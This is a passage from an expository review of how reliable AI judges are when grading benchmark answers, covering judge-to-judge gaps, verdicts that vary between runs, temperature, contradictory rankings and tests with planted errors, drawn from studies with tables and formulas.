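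A gap of that size can reverse a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.6's responses scored 73.3% with GPT-5.5 as the judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses scored 76.8% with Opus 4.6 as the judge. Someone who compared those two figures from separate reports would conclude that Sonnet 4.6 was better at the task, yet all three judges ranked Opus 4.6 first.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. The benchmark gives models 1,000 tasks that require external tools such as search engines and databases. Experts listed the facts that a good answer should contain, and the judge decides, for each fact, whether the answer states it fully, partly or not at all. An answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit. Across 20 models' answers, the pass rates were 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4.

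Two features of this rubric may have made the judges agree more closely. Under the 75% rule, a disagreement over one fact often doesn't change the result, and the instructions specify how far a number may differ from the expected one. But the judges and tasks also differ from those in *COMPLEXIF*, so the comparison can't isolate the rubric's effect.

### The strictest judge can depend on the criterion

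A single average can hide much larger differences between judges on individual criteria. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 chatbot messages from simulated conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. All three judges used the same prompt and scored each message from 0 to 5 on up to six criteria. A score below a fixed cut-off counted as a failure.

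| Share of relevant messages that the judge failed | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Safety of advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

Claude failed the most messages on crisis handling and advice, but GPT-5.4 mini was the strictest on boundaries. Gemini was the most lenient on all three.

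The crisis figures measure how often each judge found the chatbot's response inadequate, not how often the judge recognised a crisis. On a separate yes-or-no question about whether there was a crisis, Claude answered yes for 16.2% of messages, Gemini for 12.0% and GPT-5.4 mini for 10.7%, and all three agreed on more than 93%. Gemini recognised crises about as well as the others but judged the responses far more leniently. For example, it gave 5 out of 5 for crisis handling to a warm reply to a user holding blades, even though the chatbot didn't offer crisis resources or involve the parent who was present.

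Every judge also graded messages from its own model family, so Keeman and Keeman could check for self-preference. Gemini scored its family's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, which Keeman and Keeman call a self-preference premium. They found no such premium for Claude, which scored its family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did.

Those comparisons mix self-preference with general strictness. Gemini was lenient towards everyone, and the reported averages imply that it scored other families' messages about 0.56 points higher than its fellow judges did. Only the remaining 0.43 points of its gap on its own family's messages are specific to that family. Claude scored other families' messages about 0.89 points lower than its fellow judges did, but its own family's only 0.12 lower. That gives its own family a relative advantage of 0.77, larger than Gemini's.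 Even these adjusted figures may not reflect favouritism. The scale stops at 5, so judges have less room to disagree about good messages than about poor ones, and all three judges gave Gemini's messages the lowest scores.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-OSS 120B, which was both a judge and one of the 14 models tested. It scored its own responses 2.8 points higher than the other judges did. But compared with those judges, it also scored other weak models higher, including one unrelated model by 3.9 points, and scored the strongest models lower.

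### When changing the judge changes almost nothing

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) reports nearly perfect agreement between two judges. Its benchmark has 1,116 questions about laboratory data, each with a reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and then it and GPT-5.5 separately judged the answers. Gemini passed 504 and GPT-5.5 passed 505. Both returned a usable verdict on 1,111 answers and agreed on all but one of them.

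These judges had very little to decide because they compared a final answer with the reference, under instructions that required multiple-choice letters to match exactly and numbers to fall within a stated range. The audit covers the answers of only one model, so it doesn't show whether agreement would be as high for models that write less clear final answers. Still, a judge's strictness on one task is a poor guide to its strictness on another. GPT-5.5 was the strictest of three judges in *COMPLEXIF* but indistinguishable from Gemini in this audit, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge in *COMPLEXIF* but only the middle one in *MCP-Atlas*.

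Putting the results side by side suggests that judges differ more when the rubric leaves more to their discretion.

| What the judge decides | Source | Most lenient | Strictest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the final answer match the reference? | Han and colleagues | 45.3% | 45.2% | 0.1 |
| Does the answer state the listed facts? | Bandi and colleagues | 65.4% | 62.3% | 3.1 |
| Does the response meet every rubric item? | Xu and colleagues | 68.1% | 61.2% | 6.9 |
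| How well does the description do on shared questions? | Abdoli and colleagues | 72.8% | 64.8% | 8.0 |
| Was the crisis handled acceptably? | Keeman and Keeman | 90.3% | 69.2% | 21.1 |
| How good is the description overall? | Abdoli and colleagues | 64.0% | 17.8% | 46.2 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since some are pass rates and others are average scores, and the judges and answers vary. The two rows from Abdoli and colleagues are the most informative pair because the same three judges graded the same descriptions in both. The judges' scores were much closer together when they answered specific questions than when they gave overall marks, although the heavy weight on the hallucination penalty accounts for some of that difference.

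### Why rankings usually survive a change of judge

Although pass rates moved in *COMPLEXIF* and *MCP-Atlas*, the order of the models hardly changed. In *COMPLEXIF*, the rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A simple model of the scores explains why. Suppose model *i* receives the score *y* from judge *j*:

y_ij = q_i + b_j + e_ij

Here q is the quality of the model's answers, b is the judge's general leniency, and e is anything the judge does differently for that model. Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same judge removes b. The order of the models can change only if the differences in e outweigh the difference in q.

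Changing the judge mainly reorders models with similar scores. *MCP-Atlas* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.9 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when Gemini was the judge, 0.7 points behind under GPT-5.4 and 1.9 points behind under Claude Opus 4.6. It ranked second, third or fifth depending on the judge, and its lowest rank came from the judge in its own family. The gap between the best and worst models was 41 or 42 points under every judge. Judges can easily reach a high rank correlation when a benchmark covers models of very different ability, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the top few are in the right order.

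Error bars on a leaderboard usually don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. Bandi and colleagues give Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a margin of ±2.5 points, calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks. Changing the judge moved each model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points on the same tasks.

*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) found the same stability with more judges. In this peer-grading study, 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10. Some judges were clearly more severe than others, and the correlation between two judges' scores averaged a moderate 0.609. Correcting for severity still moved no model by more than two places in the ranking, as expected from the formula when almost the same judges grade every model.

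Margalit and colleagues also tried the method on two existing benchmarks with known answers, where a model's average grade from its peers correlated closely with its accuracy (0.904 and 0.873). On questions the models had written, one of the researchers rated individual answers by hand, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.520 with the peer grades. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ and the first result compares whole models rather than individual answers. But averaging over hundreds of verdicts can produce a good ranking even when the judges' individual verdicts are unreliable.

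Averaging scores can't remove an error that all the judges share. Keeman and Keeman describe warm but empty messages that all three of their judges scored 4 or 5 for empathy and a psychologist scored 1 or 2. Replacing one of those judges with another would not have exposed the problem.

### What disagreement reveals about errors

Disagreement does set a minimum on how often judges are wrong. If each item has one right verdict, pass or fail, then exactly one of two judges is wrong whenever they disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their error rates therefore add up as follows:

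(error rate of judge 1) + (error rate of judge 2) = D + 2B

When two judges give different verdicts on an item, at least one of them is wrong. At least one judge must therefore have an error rate of at least half the share of items on which they disagree. In *COMPLEXIF*, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B disagreed on 7.3% of the items they judged, so at least one of them was wrong on 3.65% or more. If Claude and Gemini scored the same crisis messages in *aipsy-judge*, they disagreed on at least 21.1% of them, and at least one was wrong on more than 10%.

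The formula doesn't identify which judge that was. Claude may have caught failures that Gemini missed, or it may have marked acceptable replies as failures. A psychologist's scores were much closer to Claude's than to Gemini's, but they covered only about 11 crisis messages.

The formula also doesn't give a maximum, because B is unknown. The two judges in the *Science Edge Evaluation* audit disagreed on only 0.09% of answers, but a mistake in a reference answer would lead both to the same wrong verdict.

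A team that only needs to know which of two judges is more accurate can have experts label just the items on which the judges disagree. Items that both judges get wrong add equally to their error rates, so they don't affect the difference between them. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in *COMPLEXIF*, this would mean labelling about 55 of every 1,000 judged items. Estimating how many mistakes each judge makes would also require labels for a sample of the items on which they agree.

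## Running the same judge again to measure consistency

Running a judge several times on the same answer, with the same prompt and settings, shows how much of the difference between two verdicts could be due to chance. This doesn't require an answer key. Abdoli and colleagues used single runs, so they couldn't measure this.

Verdicts change mainly because a language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable option, so in theory its verdict never changes.

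### Four ways to count the same changes

Suppose a pass-or-fail judge gives its usual verdict in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate as the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

By this definition the judge has a flip rate of 20%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A third measure, exact repetition, is the share of answers on which every run returns the same verdict. With three runs it is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%, and it falls with each extra run. Depending on the measure, the same judge looks 80%, 68% or 52% consistent.

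These measures don't correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha does, like Cohen's kappa, but it also handles more than two runs, as well as ordered scales, where a jump from 1 to 5 should count for more than a step from 4 to 5:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between runs, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were randomly shuffled among the answers. Researchers interpret the result as they would kappa and commonly look for at least 0.8.

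Alpha, like kappa, depends on the mix of verdicts. Suppose two runs disagree on 5% of answers. If the judge passes half of the answers, D_e is 0.5 and alpha is 0.90. If it passes 95% of them, D_e is 0.095 and alpha is 0.47. A low alpha can therefore mean that verdicts change often, or that the judge gives almost every answer the same verdict.

### How often verdicts change

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each. On the SummaC benchmark, a judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, it decides which of two chatbots handled a conversation better, or declares a tie.

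| Krippendorff's alpha over three runs | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Qwen3 was the steadiest of the three, but it gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases.

Consistency also depended on the criterion. On a third benchmark, SummEval, the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek and Qwen3 repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alpha for fluency. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, point out that the SummEval summaries are uniformly fluent, which may partly explain the low alpha. If most summaries deserve the same score, D_e is small, and a few changed scores are enough to lower alpha.

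Yagubyan's study used fewer questions and many more runs. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the flip rates are probably higher than they would be for clearly different answers. The mean flip rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, but GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight others and GPT-4.1-mini on ten. The highest flip rate was 56%. It could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie, so the most common verdict could come from fewer than half of the runs.

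A single run matched the same judge's most common verdict about 86% of the time, while the two judges' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Yagubyan suggests that the choice of judge may therefore harm a benchmark more than random variation within one judge. The evidence for this is weak. Two single runs of one judge would agree less than 86% of the time, because either run could differ from the judge's most common verdict. The 76% leaves out much of this randomness because it compares only the most common verdicts. It also has a margin of error of about 15 points, since there were only 29 questions. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the changes in a judge's verdict may come from the order rather than chance.

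The judges also scored each answer individually 50 times. A single score out of 10 had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. For answers this close, an 8 and a 9 from single runs are weak evidence of which is better.

### What a majority vote buys

The usual remedy is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. If each independent run gives the usual verdict with probability p, a majority of three gives it with probability

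p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The first term covers three matching runs, and the second covers the three ways exactly one run can differ.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps least with the verdicts that most need it, those close to a coin flip. This explains why Yagubyan's judges needed so many runs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. If every question had been equally unstable, three runs would have matched it 95% of the time by the formula. In practice, three runs reached about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. Three runs were enough for 95% on the 14 steadiest questions. The other 15 questions needed 15 runs to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with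 50. Running every item a few times and adding runs only where the verdicts split therefore takes fewer runs overall.

Voting slightly improved the balanced accuracy of all three judges on SummaC, where Haldar and Hockenmaier could check verdicts against human labels, though it can also reinforce a wrong verdict. The table shows these results and the balanced accuracy with random sampling turned off, so that the judge always returned the same verdict.

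| Balanced accuracy on SummaC | One run (average) | Vote of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy. The loss is 1.4 to 3.0 points compared with a majority vote over sampled runs, but only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run, which is no more than the typical variation between single runs. Without sampling, the judge gives one verdict, which may differ from the one most sampled runs would give.

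### Temperature 0 and newer judges

Commercial models can change their verdicts even at temperature 0. In Yagubyan's test, that setting cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to the chosen temperature, depending on the judge. Ayyagari suggests, but did not test, that the rest may come from the way cloud providers run the models. A server processes many customers' requests together, and tiny rounding differences that depend on the batch can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

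Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on a Google cloud platform. Each judge compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline model. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, pairs of runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two Claude judges come from the same developer and ran on the same platform, so neither the developer nor the platform explains the gap between them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also found Haiku 4.5 consistent at temperature 0, with 94% of its scores identical across three runs.

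On items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed, which implies that its verdict changed on only roughly one item in eight. These changes largely averaged out over the benchmark. Gemini chose the same top models in all ten runs, however many top models Ayyagari looked at, although neighbours in the middle of the ranking could swap places. The Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five models differed between about half of the pairs of runs.

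For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran more recent models as judges three to five times at temperature 0 on MT-Bench and JudgeBench in March and April 2026. JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct.

| Krippendorff's alpha at temperature 0 | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
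| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 |

All four are far above the 0.265 to 0.563 that Haldar and Hockenmaier measured on MT-Bench. But their judges ran with sampling on, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from the temperature setting. These figures also may not hold for later versions, since a provider's update can change a judge's behaviour.

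### Verdicts that contradict each other

A judge can give the same verdicts on every run, and those verdicts can still contradict each other in the ways Li and colleagues pointed out. Its scores may conflict with its direct comparisons, or its comparisons may form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) that no ranking can fit.

Gupta and Kumar looked for cycles in comparisons of news summaries by Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. For each of 30 articles, a judge compared every pair of eight summaries on one criterion at a time. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle.

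The second range sounds much worse, mostly because each article's eight summaries form 56 sets of three. If 0.8% of sets form cycles and these are spread evenly across articles, about 36% of articles will have at least one, close to the 33% Gupta and Kumar found for Llama on coherence, the combination with the lowest rate. Mistral's cycles on coherence were more concentrated. On its worst article, 30% of the sets formed cycles, more than the 25% that random choices would produce on average.

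Some cycles were expected because the judges had to pick a winner even between summaries of equal quality. Removing the cycles with as few reversals as possible didn't reliably help. On coherence, it brought one judge's ranking of the summarising systems closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away and left two as close as before. Llama had both the lowest share of articles with cycles (33%, for coherence) and the highest (67%, for fluency), which again suggests that the criterion matters as well as the judge.

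Gupta and Kumar also calculated how wide a range around the judge's score must be to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the range covered about three of the five possible scores. For fluency, it covered nearly all five, so the judge's score hardly narrowed down the human one. They recommend using the width to decide which answers need human review. But their method adds the same margin to every score from a given judge on a given criterion, and the range is narrower only where the end of the scale cuts it off. The width therefore reflects how close a score is to 1 or 5, and can't distinguish an easy answer from a hard one with the same score.

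*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) let judges declare ties and used a broader definition of contradiction. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.2% of sets of five answers contained a contradiction, and with GPT-4o, 24.3% did. Most of these were conflicts between ties rather than cycles. For example, the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, yet prefers C to A. This can happen without any error of reasoning. Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C are 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8, and the judge can detect only differences of at least 0.5. It will call A and B a tie, call B and C a tie, and correctly prefer C to A.

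Llama's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs, and GPT-4o's did on 28.0%. A pair counts as a conflict if both answers score 4 out of 5 but the judge prefers one of them, so some of these conflicts come from the coarse scale rather than a reversed preference.

To reduce both problems, Wang and colleagues use a 100-point scale and average the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each. For comparisons, they add the model's probabilities from both presentation orders. With GPT-4o, contradictions fell from 24.3% to 6.0% of sets, but agreement with the reference preferences rose only from 78.7% to 81.5%.

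The order of the answers causes contradictions too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges with a method called Sage. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared six answers in all 15 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The researchers counted order conflicts, which are pairs where the two orders led to different verdicts, and the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

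| | Order conflicts, easy | Changes needed, easy | Order conflicts, hard | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 2.24 | 33.2% | 6.52 |

The abstract's claim that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases fits only Gemini. The human figures, from 50 questions, aren't a fair baseline for a single judge, because different people judged the two orders of each pair and the figures therefore include disagreement between people.

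Resolving each order conflict requires changing at least one verdict. On the hard set, Gemini has order conflicts on 25% of 15 pairs, which account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08 changes it needs, so cycles add little. If a correct ranking exists, at least 4.08 of Gemini's 30 verdicts (14%) were wrong, as were at least 22% of GPT-5-Chat's verdicts.

The judges saw each pair only once in each order, at their default temperature, so an order conflict could come from position or from random variation. Repeating each order several times would distinguish the two. Conflicts may also arise because a judge applies different criteria to different pairs. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, order conflicts fell by 16%.

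Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer order conflicts than GPT-5-Chat but was less consistent in another respect. On the hard set, its separate scores matched its direct comparisons on 32.5% of pairs, compared with 41.5% for GPT-5-Chat.

### Errors that survive repetition

Averaging several runs reduces only the part of the error that varies between them. If a judge's score for an answer is off by a stable amount b, and its runs vary around that with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of n runs is

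b² + σ²/n

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows how large the first term can be. Two small judges that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
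| Typical spread between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score above the human one | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more repeatable judge, but its scores were further from the human scores. Averaging three of its runs cuts the random spread from about 0.28 points to 0.16, but its scores remain 23 points too high on average. A team with human scores for some of the answers could subtract the 23 points, but that wouldn't raise the correlation with human scores, which is low even after Tiwari averaged the three runs. Noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlation either, because the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very small, old type of model, so these judges might do better or worse on answers from more capable models.

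The same pattern appears among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992, higher than any of the newer judges in the table above, but also the strongest position bias. The share of comparisons won by the answer in one position was 19 percentage points from the expected 50%. On JudgeBench, its kappa with the correct labels was 0.289, compared with 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rerunning Qwen with the answers in the same order would mostly reproduce its position bias, while swapping them would expose it. But Judge B passed the wrong South Pole date every time, and no number of reruns would expose an error like that, only a test in which someone already knows the date is wrong.

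## Planting errors to see which judges notice

To test whether a judge notices errors, researchers take an answer they believe is sound, change it in one known way and compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions. In the South Pole example, they would change the correct year, 1911, to 1912. Complaints unrelated to the planted error, such as Judge C's objection to the missing word "leader", apply to both versions, so the comparison filters them out.

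Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, uses a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty version − pairs where it flags only the original) / all pairs

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 pairs. It flags both versions in 20 pairs, only the faulty version in 50, only the original in 5, and neither in 25. Its hit rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 25%, so Δ is 0.45. Δ is Youden's J, measured on matched pairs.

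Many tests also include harmless edits, such as paraphrases, because a judge might react to any change in wording. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a testing tool that generates both kinds of edit automatically.

### Overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues used both kinds of edit to measure S, the share of verdicts that survive a harmless edit, and R, the share that change after an edit that should matter. Their experiment had four steps:

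1. A language model edited sentences about scientific findings. Some edits widened the claim, for example from "this basin" to "all basins". Others strengthened it, for example from "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise". Harmless edits changed only the form.
2. A model from a different family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed.
3. Three people labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. They decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported.
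4. Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that S was at least 0.90.

| Judge | S | R | R, widened claims | R, strengthened claims | Same grade when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 100% |
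| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 97% |
| **Average** | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about a third of the edits that should have mattered, and after about 5% of the harmless ones. Even Haiku missed 44% of the meaningful changes. (The paper's text gives Haiku an S of 0.945, but that is the average for all seven judges.)

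The judges are only roughly matched on S. With 96 harmless edits, an S of 0.979 means about two changed verdicts and 0.906 means about nine. Judges with a lower S could change their verdicts more readily, which may have raised their R. Subtracting each judge's rate of change on harmless edits from its R puts Gemini (0.376) ahead of Nemotron (0.353), but Haiku stays first (0.478) and Llama last (0.072).

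Haiku gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0, although it was very consistent in the repeated-run studies. Random variation still can't explain most of its R, because it would also have changed Haiku's verdicts after harmless edits, and only about 8% of those verdicts changed.

All seven judges reacted more often to widened claims than to strengthened ones, although for Llama the difference was only 0.003. The pattern is less consistent across individual edits.

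| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | widened | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | widened | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | strengthened | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | widened | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | widened | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | strengthened | 23.5% |
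| Remove a hedge ("may") | strengthened | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | harmless | 8.4% |
| Use more formal wording | harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | harmless | 2.9% |

Judges noticed a missing condition more often than they noticed two of the four kinds of widening. Chen and colleagues found that the results fitted somewhat better with another grouping, which separates changes to hedges and intensifiers from edits that change an explicit part of the claim's scope. They chose that grouping after seeing the data, so it needs a new test, but changes to hedges and intensifiers were clearly the hardest for these judges to notice.

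The experiment provides little evidence about the strongest judges, since most of the seven are small or cheap models. It covers only one criterion, overclaiming, and its S leaves out the two kinds of lengthening edit on which the annotators disagreed. Chen and colleagues also claim in the abstract that asking for accuracy has opposite effects on widening and strengthening, and they describe tests of voting and groups of judges in the conclusion, but they ran no experiments on any of these.

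### Harmless changes and nonsensical answers

Their harmless edits rarely changed a verdict, but other irrelevant changes can have large effects. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges whether a chatbot's answer or an altered copy of it was safer. The right verdict was always a tie. One alteration added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before the answer and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. Another rephrased the answer at greater length.

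In a second test, the researchers altered every answer from one of the two models being compared and measured how far that model's win rate moved.

| Judge | Net preference for the apology | Net preference for longer wording | Change in win rate from the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | −25% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | −14% | 13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | −12% | 10 points |
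| Mistral Large | 39% | −5% | 1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 0% | 1 point |
| Command R | −49% | 8% | −8 points |

When the answers were otherwise identical, GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the one with the apology. The apology had a much smaller effect in the more realistic case, where the answers also differed in other ways. Longer wording had little effect on win rates, and in the first test most judges slightly favored the shorter answer. Both changes had almost no effect on Command R Plus's choices, but swapping the order of two models' answers moved the win rates it gave by 13 points.

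These judges date from 2024, so newer ones may react differently to an apology. Length seems to have little effect on newer judges too, since Norman and colleagues found almost no effect in their audit of 21 judges. *MAWILE* (2026) tested judges with several kinds of edit and found that the more accurate ones were often better at noticing real declines in quality, but not necessarily less affected by irrelevant changes.

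At the other extreme, some small judges give moderate scores to answers that make no sense. In Šindelář and Bojar (2025), *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, three judges scored answers to questions about a supplied text from 0 to 100. The researchers then shuffled the words in the answers or replaced the text with an unrelated one, so most scores should have fallen close to 0. GPT-4.1 nano's average fell from 65.5 to 13.3 and Gemma 3 27B's from 82.9 to 32.9, but Mistral 7B's fell only from 62.5 to 55.4.

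In two other tests with mismatched or garbled questions and answers, Gemma still gave average scores of 59.4 and 67.4. Some of those scores may be fair, because an answer deserves credit for pointing out that the text doesn't address the question. But Mistral's scores for shuffled answers suggest that a judge can miss even obvious errors.

### Errors in medicine, mathematics and engineering

Ghafouri tested judges on AI agents that work with simulated patient records. An agent might, for example, check a patient's potassium level and order a dose. The test used 416 planted faults of eight types, such as a tenfold change in dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test.

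When the six judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. For faults that left the answer unchanged, Δ was −0.01. No judge could have done better on these faults, because the faulty and correct versions looked identical. When the judges also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it had received, the average Δ rose to 0.75. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) proposes as a general standard that the material shown to a judge must let it distinguish cases that deserve different verdicts. Replacing the judge won't help if the material doesn't meet this standard.

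The table gives each judge's results with the full information. d′ (discrimination) and c (threshold) are calculated from the reported rates.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Δ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 2.92 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 2.87 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 2.83 | −0.34 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 2.65 | 0.55 |
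| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 2.88 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 2.25 | 0.00 |

The gpt-oss 120B judge has a much higher hit rate than gpt-oss 20B, mostly because it flags runs more readily. Their d′ values are nearly the same, so the hit rate alone exaggerates the larger model's advantage at finding errors. The d′ comparison is rough, because a false-alarm rate of 1% is rounded and d′ assumes equal spreads. Ghafouri's comparison of the judges' confidence ratings does favour the larger model.

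Detection also depended on the type of fault. A majority of the judges caught every swapped unit and 95% of the skipped laboratory tests, but only 35% of the cases where the agent misreported a value from the record. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained for medicine, was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, missing four of nine.

A rubric can also make a capable judge miss an error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted medical errors in chatbot answers without looking at the grading rubrics. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and faulty answers, and in 80% of their reviews they found that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the two versions most often received the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the faulty version in 59.9% of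 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ties were also the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 was the judge.

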